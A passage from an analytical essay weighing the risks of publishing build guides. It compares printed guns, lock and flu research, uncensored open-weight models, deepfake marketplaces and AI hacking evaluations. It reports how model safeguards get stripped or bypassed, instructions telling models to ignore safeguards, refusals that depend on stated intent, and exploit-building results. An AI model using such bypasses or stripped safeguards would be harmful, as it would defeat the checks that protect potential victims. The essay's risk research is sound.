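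Other counts show similar growth. The trade site 3DPrint.com tallied arrests in *3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady, Yet Lower than 2023*. WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) reported police figures that the campaign group Everytown collected from 20 US cities. *Printing Terror* includes a count from Ontario, Canada, and its own count of cases involving right-wing extremists.

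| What was counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests worldwide (*3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady, Yet Lower than 2023*) | 1 in 2013 | 142 in 2023 |
| Printed guns recovered in 20 US cities (Everytown) | 32 in 2020 | 325 in 2024 |
| Privately made guns, printed or not, sent for tracing in Ontario (*Printing Terror*) | 5 in 2020 | 213 in 2023 |
| Right-wing extremist cases worldwide (*Printing Terror*) | 1 in 2017 | 11 in 2023 |

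Some of this growth probably reflects closer attention. Schaufelbühl and colleagues note that police published more reports from 2021 onwards and that press coverage followed. The numbers are also small compared with those for other guns. US police seize tens of thousands of firearms a year, according to The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025). Everytown found that recoveries of printed guns rose while total recoveries of crime guns fell. Still, a tenfold rise in the same 20 cities over four years is hard to explain by attention alone.

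Because of this delay, early checks for harm from a new kind of guide can be misleading. Someone who looked in 2018, five years after the first release, would have found a handful of cases and might have concluded that publication was safe. Schaufelbühl and colleagues attribute the later rise partly to more reliable designs, easier sharing of expertise, and better instructions and documentation. The idea had been public since 2013, so these improvements may have done more damage than the original announcement. But good printers also became much cheaper over the same years, and it isn't possible to separate the two causes using any of these counts.

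Of the 186 known cases, 164 were seizures with no reported shot. Somebody fired a printed gun or a gun with printed parts in only eight cases, some of them perhaps by accident. The other cases were not necessarily harmless, since police may have seized some of the guns before their owners could use them.

*Printing Terror* found 35 cases involving right-wing extremists and printed guns between January 2017 and June 2024. In 22 of them someone tried to make or obtain a printed gun, and in another 12 the person had only the files. The United Kingdom accounted for nine cases, partly because prosecutors there can use terrorism law against people who hold such files, so the count reflects law enforcement as well as danger. One British defendant tried to print a gun but made nothing resembling one. The hijackings and high-profile assassinations that commentators predicted in 2013 had not happened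 by mid-2024.

Extremists also have other ways to get guns. A policy brief by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, ICCT (2024), drew on 118 cases of right-wing extremists acquiring firearms in Europe. They bought guns legally or on illicit markets, stole them from the police and the military, and made their own. A printable design adds little for extremists who already have a supplier, but more for somebody who has no criminal contacts and wants to avoid the checks on a legal purchase.

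One capable reader of a guide can supply hundreds of people who never open it. *Printing Terror* describes a West Virginia man who sold more than 600 printed parts that convert guns to automatic fire. One customer killed two people in California in 2020, but neither court documents nor press reports establish whether he used the part. Even when a killing is well documented, it may be unclear whether the published instructions contributed to it.

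Myanmar provides the best evidence that printable designs can give people weapons they would otherwise lack. Resistance groups there have fought the military government since the 2021 coup and have been severely short of weapons (The Diplomat, 2025). A researcher writing for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology counted at least 21 incidents in which people made and used printed guns in the conflict. The army seized 60 printed guns in raids in September 2023 and another 30 in May 2024. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Anti-Junta Rebels Resort to 3D-Printed Weapons in Myanmar*, rebels use home-made weapons in hit-and-run attacks, which let them capture better ones.

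Whether this counts as misuse depends on one's view of the war. Many gun designers were enthusiastic about this use, and many prominent ones condemned right-wing extremists who used the same kind of files. Their approval made no practical difference, because the design most common in Myanmar was also offered in all four European sales that Schaufelbühl and colleagues found, and nobody could withdraw it from one group and leave it with the other.

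Like publishers of printed-gun files, publishers of AI build guides cannot take their files back. The equipment for a printed gun is about as ordinary as the parts of a home camera, since a basic printer costs about $300. A camera that comes with an installer, as Secluso's does, probably takes less skill to build than a printed gun, which can fail even when its maker follows the instructions. Adding face matching takes more work, but a better installer could remove much of it, as better designs and instructions did for printed guns.

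Printed guns and face-matching cameras differ most in how society can respond. A gun needs ammunition, which many countries control, and possessing an unlicensed gun is often a crime, so police can act before anybody is hurt. Face-matching cameras can pass for ordinary ones, so police are unlikely to recover many, and a record as good as the one for printed guns may never exist. A single misuse of a gun is also more likely to kill, so a risk of misuse high enough to justify withholding gun designs may not justify withholding camera guides.

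### Master keys and bird flu

In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Many offices, hotels and apartment blocks use master-key systems. Blaze wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of replacing the system, which, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, somebody would have to do by hand in each building. Researchers in computer security, Blaze's field, usually publish flaws, but locksmiths did not share that habit, and they accused Blaze of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe give no figures on break-ins, so the case cannot show whether the paper increased crime.

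The lock attack resembles face matching in one important way, since both are most dangerous in the hands of people close to the target. Tenants and employees already have the ordinary key that the attack requires, and a former partner already has photographs of the victim. Publishing the lock flaw has some value as a warning because building owners can pay for new locks, whereas people who learn that home cameras can recognise faces can't replace their faces.

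In the bird flu dispute, the possible harm was much larger, but far fewer people could have misused the research. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended *redaction*, meaning that the journals would publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

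The plan to redact the papers lasted about three months. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the US board read revised versions of both papers and voted to change its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Redaction had also raised a practical problem, because legitimate researchers would still need the missing details and nobody had a working system for deciding who should get them. Both papers appeared in full by June.

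No publicly known attack has used either paper, but that is weak evidence that instructions in general are safe to publish. Repeating the experiments took a specialised laboratory, trained virologists and samples of the virus, so most readers could not have used the full text to cause harm. Build guides are written for people with none of these advantages. Health officials could also use the mutations to look for dangerous strains, whereas the exact steps for building a camera do little to help a victim of stalking.

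Redaction would probably work less well for a camera guide too. Few people could have filled the gaps in the flu papers, but any competent hobbyist can post a missing step on a forum, and an AI assistant may supply it on request. *Gated access*, which means giving the full text only to vetted applicants, would be no easier. The flu researchers belonged to known institutions that could vouch for them, but a householder who wants a security camera usually has nobody to do so.

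## What downloads and installations show

A misused local system usually leaves no trace outside its owner's home. WYSU (2026) reported that this makes it hard to get a full picture of how people use open-weight models. Researchers have therefore counted what is public, such as copies of models, programs built on them, servers left open to the internet, and patents that cite published research. These counts are good evidence of supply and some evidence of demand, but they do not show how many people have been harmed.

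### Models republished without safeguards

People can remove the safeguards that a developer trained into an open-weight model and publish the altered version. The most detailed study of this practice is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the security company 10a Labs. The company searched the download site Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It had an AI model, GPT-5, sort the 17,727 results, about 30 per cent of which were irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original models without safeguards and 8,164 copies repackaged in compressed form, or about 2.4 copies for each original.

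Removing safeguards and compressing the resulting models are mostly the work of different people. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published originals, and 61 per cent of them had published only one. Compression is much more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52 per cent of the compressed copies. One of the three takes requests from the public. Models without safeguards made up only 6 per cent of another's output, so some compression probably happens without any particular interest in safeguards. The third has since disappeared from the site with all its models, but 10a Labs reports that its 936 copies survive elsewhere.

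Other counts differ because researchers define such models differently. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 models without safeguards, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. But their count included ordinary models that never had safeguards. The most popular model, with over 19 million downloads, was one of these, and most people who downloaded it probably wanted a general-purpose model. Even 19 million is a small share of the 1.7 billion downloads Hugging Face had reached by August 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

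Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), found that more than half of the models without safeguards were in a format meant for consumer hardware, but that uncompressed versions were still the most downloaded. This seems to count against the importance of packaging, but it may only mean that skilled users download the full version and compress it themselves, or that people who run large servers download more often. Download counts alone cannot settle this, because they do not show who downloaded a model or whether anybody ran it.

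### What people built with them

Applications are better evidence of use than downloads, because somebody has at least done some work with the model. 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a model without safeguards. 10a Labs again relied mainly on GPT-5 to classify the results, and no person checked a sample of the labels. It classed 411 of the applications (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malicious software or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 (75 per cent) as ambiguous.

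These two labels cover every application, so none counted as harmless. However, 16 per cent of the applications processed documents, and 37 per cent were general chatbots. A novelist, or a lawyer summarising a violent case file, may prefer a model that never refuses. Another 16 per cent were cybersecurity tools, which both attackers and professional testers can use, and only nine applications were dedicated generators of malicious software. The 25 per cent is therefore a rough estimate of the share of applications openly built for harm. It does not measure the share of users who do harm, and the other 75 per cent is not evidence of hidden misuse.

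Most of the applications also seem to be obscure. Together they had about 11,600 stars, or roughly seven each. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and an application with none may have no users apart from its author. But one application can serve many people who could not have installed a model, and 110 of the applications mentioned connecting a model to a messaging service, where anyone can talk to it. Lin and colleagues mention a commercial service that reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month.

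Lin and colleagues also looked at three underground forums and found 32 listings about models without safeguards. Experienced members gave newcomers detailed instructions and ready-made scripts for building their own alternatives to commercial criminal services. This is the closest these studies come to a build guide written for misuse. Members of such a forum would have the instructions regardless of what respectable publishers did.

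### Ease of installation and the number of models

The theory of who gains from published instructions predicts that packaging increases use, and the 10a Labs study also provides evidence on this. People created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to speed up in mid-2025, before the supply of models surged that November, so the surge cannot explain the earlier growth in applications.

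10a Labs thinks ease of installation explains it better. Around mid-2025, a popular program that downloads and runs a model with a single command was maturing. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention this program, while 14 per cent mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. Thirty per cent of the applications use one family of models, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to that family being readily available in the program. Builders apparently chose models that were easy to install and ignored most of the thousands of others.

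The choice of model is good evidence that convenience matters, but the timing is weaker evidence that convenience caused the growth. Local models and AI coding assistants were also improving throughout this period. 10a Labs gives no figures for applications built on ordinary open-weight models. If the number of these applications also grew about fivefold, the growth would have little to do with safeguards. The count may also miss older projects that their developers have deleted, which would make the increase look steeper than it was.

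The supply of models also grew after a simpler tool for removing safeguards appeared in November 2025. Until then, removing them took some knowledge of how models work internally. The output of original models without safeguards rose from an average of about 89 a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

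The tool very likely caused much of this increase. According to 10a Labs, nobody published a model made with it in October, but in November it accounted for 132 models, or 55.5 per cent of the month's output. Its share was about the same in early 2026. That leaves around 150 models a month apparently made in other ways, well above the earlier average of 89. Either the records understate how many people used the tool, or production was already growing for other reasons. The first is possible because a fifth of the originals carry no sign of how they were made. The second is possible because 89 is an average over almost two years, and production could have risen above it before the tool came out.

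More models do not necessarily mean more misuse. Somebody who wants a model without safeguards needs only one that works, and hundreds were available before the tool appeared. Another model is useful to that person only if it is more capable than the others, easier to run or better suited to a particular purpose. The growth in applications is therefore more worrying than the larger growth in models, although the evidence about what caused it is less clear.

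### Servers left open to strangers

Some owners of local systems accidentally or deliberately make them reachable from the internet, which lets researchers see what is installed on them. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such systems in 130 countries over 293 days. Many appeared only briefly, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity.

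SentinelLABS found that 72 per cent of the model versions on these servers whose format it recorded used strong compression, while 19 per cent used the common uncompressed format. Most were ordinary models with safeguards, but the result suggests that people run the packaged versions even if the full versions get more downloads.

At least 201 of the servers, about one in 900, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because it could see only some of the instructions. According to a news report on the same project carried by LexisNexis, the researchers could read the instructions for about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5 per cent of those could potentially enable harmful activity. This much higher figure covers anything that might help with harm, not just one recognisable type of instruction. Neither figure measures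 what anybody went on to do. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, the company behind SentinelLABS, described the uses as ["some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal"], as quoted in Carrier Management (2026).

People who never built an AI system can also misuse open servers. To find out who looks for these servers, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (*OllamaDrama*, 2026) set up four honeypots, decoy computers that record what strangers try to do to them. The decoys imitated self-hosted AI servers but ran no model. Over 84 days from the end of June 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

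| What the request was for | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the software or of the models installed | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| An answer to a prompt, or similar processing of text | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Downloading a model onto the server | 3,832 | 1.3% |
| Creating, uploading or deleting a model | 151 | 0.1% |

Most of this was automatic scanning, and some of it probably came from legitimate research projects that map the internet. Most of the prompts were trivial, such as simple sums that test whether a model is really there. About 500 of the download requests were for models without safeguards, but all the download requests came from only 45 addresses, so a few persistent visitors could account for them. Elzer and colleagues also recorded attempts to break into the servers and to use them for mining cryptocurrency.

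Only 19 prompts asked for something plainly harmful. This is weak evidence that few strangers want harmful answers, because the decoys could give only simple or prepared replies and a misuser would soon have gone elsewhere. The study is more useful as a warning to people who build their own systems. A guide that explains how to reach a home model from outside, but not how to restrict access, may leave its reader with a server that strangers can use for free. Those strangers get a local model without having to install one, and any harmful requests they make will appear to come from the server's owner.

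### Downloadable models of real people

The download counts most closely tied to victims are for models that make deepfakes, which are realistic generated images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 models labelled as depicting a celebrity on a popular site for sharing image models. They were downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most of the models were small additions to a general image model that teach it one person's appearance.

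Someone who downloads a deepfake model does not have to collect photographs or train anything. Hawkins and colleagues also labelled a separate set of popular models from two sites by hand. Of the 2,083 deepfake models in that set, 96 per cent depicted women. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one person labelled a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

The number of images is unknown. Someone who downloads a model might make thousands of images or none, and the images may not be sexual. Only 0.2 per cent of the celebrity models were labelled "nude" and 14.5 per cent "sexy", but the site's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit labels. Still, a deepfake model differs from a general chatbot without safeguards because it is made to depict a specific person. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of the subject's consent in any of the model descriptions they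 examined on Hugging Face.

Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a better open-weight image model came out that people could adapt cheaply, and by December they had reached almost 2,400 a month. Hawkins and colleagues think the new model made deepfakes more accessible. They also found that 44 per cent of the additions published for it on the site in December depicted real people, which supports this view. As with the tool for removing safeguards, a release that saved people work came just before a surge. The link is stronger here because many of the new deepfake models were built on that release, though some of their makers would presumably have used an older model if the better one had not appeared.

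A few people supply many others on this site too. The celebrity models came from 2,804 uploaders, one of whom supplied 975. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines a part of the same site where users pay others to make what they want. Of 4,847 requests between October 2023 and January 2025, 323 were for depictions of real people, and 289 of those were for women. Users had awarded payment for 84 per cent of all requests, and the recorded payments averaged about $5 to $6, a price low enough that a customer's lack of skill is hardly an obstacle.

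More than 60 per cent of all the requests were for reusable additions to a model, about twice as many as for finished images. Because the additions can be reused, one paid request can supply people who never paid. The study measures demand, not what buyers did afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues classed only 24 of the 323 requests for real people as sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable for work. In one case, a user said the photographs showed their wife, but only after others had questioned the request. Nobody on the site could check whether that was true or whether she had agreed. Requests for real people continued after the site banned them in August 2024.

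### From vision research to surveillance patents

Patents provide evidence about another group of readers, the companies and institutions that turn published research into products. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) linked more than 19,000 papers from the leading conference on computer vision, the field of teaching computers to interpret images, to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Of the 1990s papers cited by patents, half had led to at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the share was 79 per cent, and the number of papers that led to surveillance patents had risen more than fivefold.

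However, the definition of a surveillance patent is very broad. A patent qualified if it contained any term from a list that includes "surveillance" and "facial recognition" but also "street", "office" and "hand". A patent for a driverless car that watches the street would count, as might one for software that responds to hand gestures. Kalluri and colleagues checked ten patents for each term and removed unreliable terms, but they were checking for any technology that gathers data about people or the places they use, and most people would not call all of that surveillance. A paper also counted if just one qualifying patent cited it, so papers cited by many patents were more likely to count.

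A smaller part of the study, in which Kalluri and colleagues read 100 papers and 100 patents themselves, is more convincing. They found that 71 per cent of the papers and 65 per cent of the patents dealt specifically with human bodies or body parts, including faces. Analysing people is clearly a central use of this research. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) have since looked for military and surveillance ties in the sponsorship of the field's conferences.

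Even so, a patent does not mean that anyone has built a working camera. Inventors also cite earlier papers partly to show what is new about their own work, so a citation does not prove that they needed the paper. The organisations behind these patents rarely need a guide, so the study cannot show whether a step-by-step guide or an installer would let a stalker use the same technology.

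## What tests of models and of their users show

Someone who completes a build guide has a working model, so the harm the guide makes possible depends partly on what that model can do. Tests of the models measure this, unlike download counts. In 2026 government institutes, companies and non-profits tested the leading open-weight models, mostly on their ability to break into computers. This is one of the easier kinds of misuse to test safely, because testers can build a practice target and check whether the attack worked. Other researchers have tested people, giving novices a hard task and measuring whether AI gets them further than ordinary sources do.

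Many of the model tests concern GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August, but held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to work on safety. Neither model suits an ordinary home computer. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which a misuser would probably have to rent. The results therefore show roughly the most that a published model could do in 2026, and a typical home system can do less. Epoch AI estimated that a gaming card could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, which suggests that home computers may catch up before long, but the estimate came from general tests, not hacking tests.

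### The gap between open-weight and hosted models

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measured how far open-weight models trail hosted ones at hacking. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from 18 that a data analyst might manage to 8 that usually require an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well at every level as the best hosted models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also a Chinese open-weight model, matched a hosted model released five months before it.

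UK AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks. One is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which UK AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model that was also seven months older than it. UK AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long task. Nobody defends the simulated networks, so a model that gets through one might still fail against a well-protected company.

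UK AISI estimates that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind overall, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. They were also cheaper. A long network run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so someone misusing V4-Pro could make about 70 attempts for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts help less when the model keeps failing at the same step.

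The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patch that fixes it, and the model must build the most powerful exploit it can. Another test has 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

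| CAISI's test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

The ExploitBench scores include partial progress, such as making the browser crash, so GLM-5.2's 21.4 per cent does not mean that it built a complete attack for a fifth of the flaws. CAISI also switched off the outer safeguards of the three hosted models to measure the most they could do, whereas ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. For many misusers, the practical gap may therefore be smaller than the table shows, or may even favour GLM-5.2.

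The gap also depends on the cybersecurity task. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about equal to leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Defenders need both abilities, while CAISI's exploit test measures an ability more useful to attackers.

GLM-5.3 improved most on exploitation tests, where it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores, according to Z.ai's documentation on the download page, *GLM-5.3*. It uses the same underlying model as GLM-5.2, with more training. Z.ai writes that the model's exploitation ability developed faster than the company had expected. A developer can therefore make a model that others have already tested much more dangerous in about two months, and test results for one version may be a poor guide to the next.

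Anthropic's researchers published the most alarming results in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own restricted model. According to Vonk's summary, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 per cent and Mythos Preview at 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 failed them all. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are too small to show that either is better.

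CAISI found a wider gap between GLM-5.3 and US models in an assessment published twelve days earlier. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 100 per cent for the best US model, and 9.4 per cent on another exploit test, compared with 44.4 per cent. CAISI gave partial credit and counted the best of three attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best US score on each test, while Anthropic compared it with one model from April. CAISI still called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

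The security company Irregular agreed. In its tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular's agreement matters because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question, since, as Vonk points out, it sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3.

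Estimates of the lag in months differ too. Barry writes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is further behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests than CAISI estimates.

| Open-weight model | Who estimated the lag | What they used | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
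| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several hacking tests combined | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, as reported by Vonk | Several hacking tests combined | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry (Epoch AI) | Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 |

All of these estimates are short compared with the time needed to replace old equipment or change people's habits. Software makers can work faster, but GLM-5.3 may outpace them too. Lee reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim. This supports the suspicion that published exploit code will matter less as models improve.

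### How often the models refuse

Tests of GLM-5.2 seem to disagree about how often the model refuses to help with misuse. CAISI gave it 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. The non-profit SaferAI found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

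The wording of the testers' requests probably explains much of the difference. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten other exploit-building tasks without an openly malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. Its refusals therefore seem to depend on what users say they intend, and people planning misuse have no reason to reveal their intent. More cautious refusals would also hinder professional security testers, who need help with the same technical work.

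CAISI tested only what users could get by typing requests. Refusals are a weak barrier once people have the weights, and UK AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models.

In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, three simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while none worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. But Vonk explains that two of the three rely on access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. The comparison is good evidence that control over a hosted model prevents some misuse, but weaker evidence that Z.ai trained its model carelessly, since Anthropic's training might also fail if outsiders had Claude's weights.

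Vonk also reports that altered copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, so its refusals could do little to stop even people who didn't know how to remove them.

### Novices with and without AI help

Expert staff ran all of these hacking tests, and they knew what to ask for and how to recognise a working attack. In one of Anthropic's sessions, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour of their own time on it. The model produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. An hour is very little time, but a beginner might not know how to use it.

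Trials with novices test how much AI models help people without relevant training. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use only the internet, while the other can also use AI models. The groups are alike on average, so the difference in their results is an estimate of what the AI adds. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless proxy task that requires similar skills.

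The best-known trials are about biology, and the early ones found that models helped people little. In 2024 OpenAI gave questions about biological threats to 50 experts and 50 students. Those with access to its model GPT-4 scored slightly higher than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Two larger studies from 2026 reached seemingly contradictory results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 novices did practical laboratory tasks representing the steps of producing a virus, between June and August 2025. About four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the whole sequence, compared with about five with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

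Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant either. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI made people less successful) to 2.62. The trial is fairly good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit.

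*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on eight sets of problems they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.6 to 6.9. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. About 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

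The kind of task probably explains most of the difference. A model can write a correct answer for someone who does not understand it, but it cannot hold a pipette for them or notice that a sample looks wrong. The results from computer problems are probably the better guide to building a camera that matches faces, because most of the difficulty is in the software and the physical work is plugging together a few parts.

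The computer trial also found that the models often scored higher working alone than novices did when using them. Some novices must have asked poor questions or failed to use good answers. Better instructions, such as a build guide with tested settings and prompts, could narrow this gap. So could software that lets the model do the whole job by itself.

Both trials tested AI from before 2026. If open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only several months, the open-weight models of late 2026 are probably more capable than anything the participants in the laboratory trial had, so the small effect found in that trial may already be too low an estimate. Finding out would take a new trial, because a model can score much higher on written tests without making anybody better at practical work.

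### Guides, long projects and surveillance

None of these trials measures the effect of a build guide. The group without AI could use the internet, where guides are already available, so the trials compare AI help with what is already online. To measure what a particular guide adds, researchers would have to give it to one group and keep it from the other. This is difficult once anyone can find the guide with a search, but they could do it before publication, when the result would also be most useful to the author.

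Trials are also shorter than some real projects. A person who wants to harm someone may work for months, ask for help on a forum and start again after each failure, while a volunteer may give up sooner because nothing depends on success. With more time, the group without AI could catch up, which would mean short trials exaggerate what AI adds. The AI group could also benefit more from the extra time, if persistent users learn to ask better questions. The laboratory trial ran for a summer, longer than most, but that is still too short to show which is the case.

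Neither kind of test shows whether anyone will attempt an attack. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers this a reason to doubt calls for a ban on open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most urgent warnings, since altered copies were available almost at once. But a month is a short time. Printed guns seemed to cause little trouble for about seven years before cases rose sharply. Victims of a computer attack also often cannot tell which tools the attacker used.

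*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), written for Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major terrorist attack using computers, biology or chemistry. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur, and two hypothetical scenarios. Publishing predictions beforehand makes it harder to claim afterwards that any attack fits the theory. However, the predictions are difficult to check until an attack happens, and years without one would not necessarily prove them wrong. Even after an attack, investigators might struggle to establish what part a local system had played.

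*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, is more sceptical. It argues that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. That preference is a reason to worry less about models that need a data centre, but it is less reassuring about build guides and installers, which are meant to make a system cheap, reliable and easy to use.

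The tests are even less informative about surveillance, because they covered hacking and biology, where skill is usually a serious obstacle. A stalker may need very little skill to set up a camera that comes with a simple installer. If almost everyone in a trial built one, with or without the guide, researchers who counted only finished cameras would conclude that the guide made no difference, even if it had cut the work from two weeks to an afternoon. A useful trial would also need to record how long people took and how often their cameras named the right person. It would need a third group with an AI assistant but no guide, to test whether the guide still helps people who can ask an assistant.

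## Builders who published, withheld or restricted their designs

Without such a trial, the closest evidence on home-made surveillance tools comes from people who built one and had to decide how much of it to share. Most of them wanted to name police officers or immigration agents who had hidden their names or faces. Of the face-matching tools in the table, only Kyle McDonald's were open for anyone to use.

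| Builder | What they built | What they made public | Reason given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Crose, United States, 2017 | Nemesis, a detector of extremist symbols in pictures | Descriptions and sample results | To expose white nationalists | Crose warned that similar tools could track individuals |
| Colin Cheung, Hong Kong, 2019 | Face matching for police officers | A video | Officers had stopped wearing identification | Police arrested him, and he dropped the project |
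| Christopher Howell, Portland, 2020 | Face matching for police officers | A description | Officers had covered their names | He kept the tool private |
| Paolo Cirio, France, 2020 | A collection of 4,000 police faces | The faces, and a site where visitors could name them | To campaign for a ban on facial recognition | A minister threatened legal action, and Cirio took the site down |
| AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, United States, 2024 | I-XRAY, smart glasses that name strangers | A video, an outline of the parts and advice on protection | To raise awareness | More than 20 million views; others built similar glasses |
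| sts_3d, an engineer's online name, 2025 | A voice-controlled gun | Videos | Did not answer a reporter's questions | OpenAI ended the engineer's access to its model |
| Kyle McDonald, United States, 2018 and 2025 | Face search sites for police and immigration staff | Working sites, photographs included | Officers were covering their badges | About 50,000 visits to the police site, for unknown purposes |
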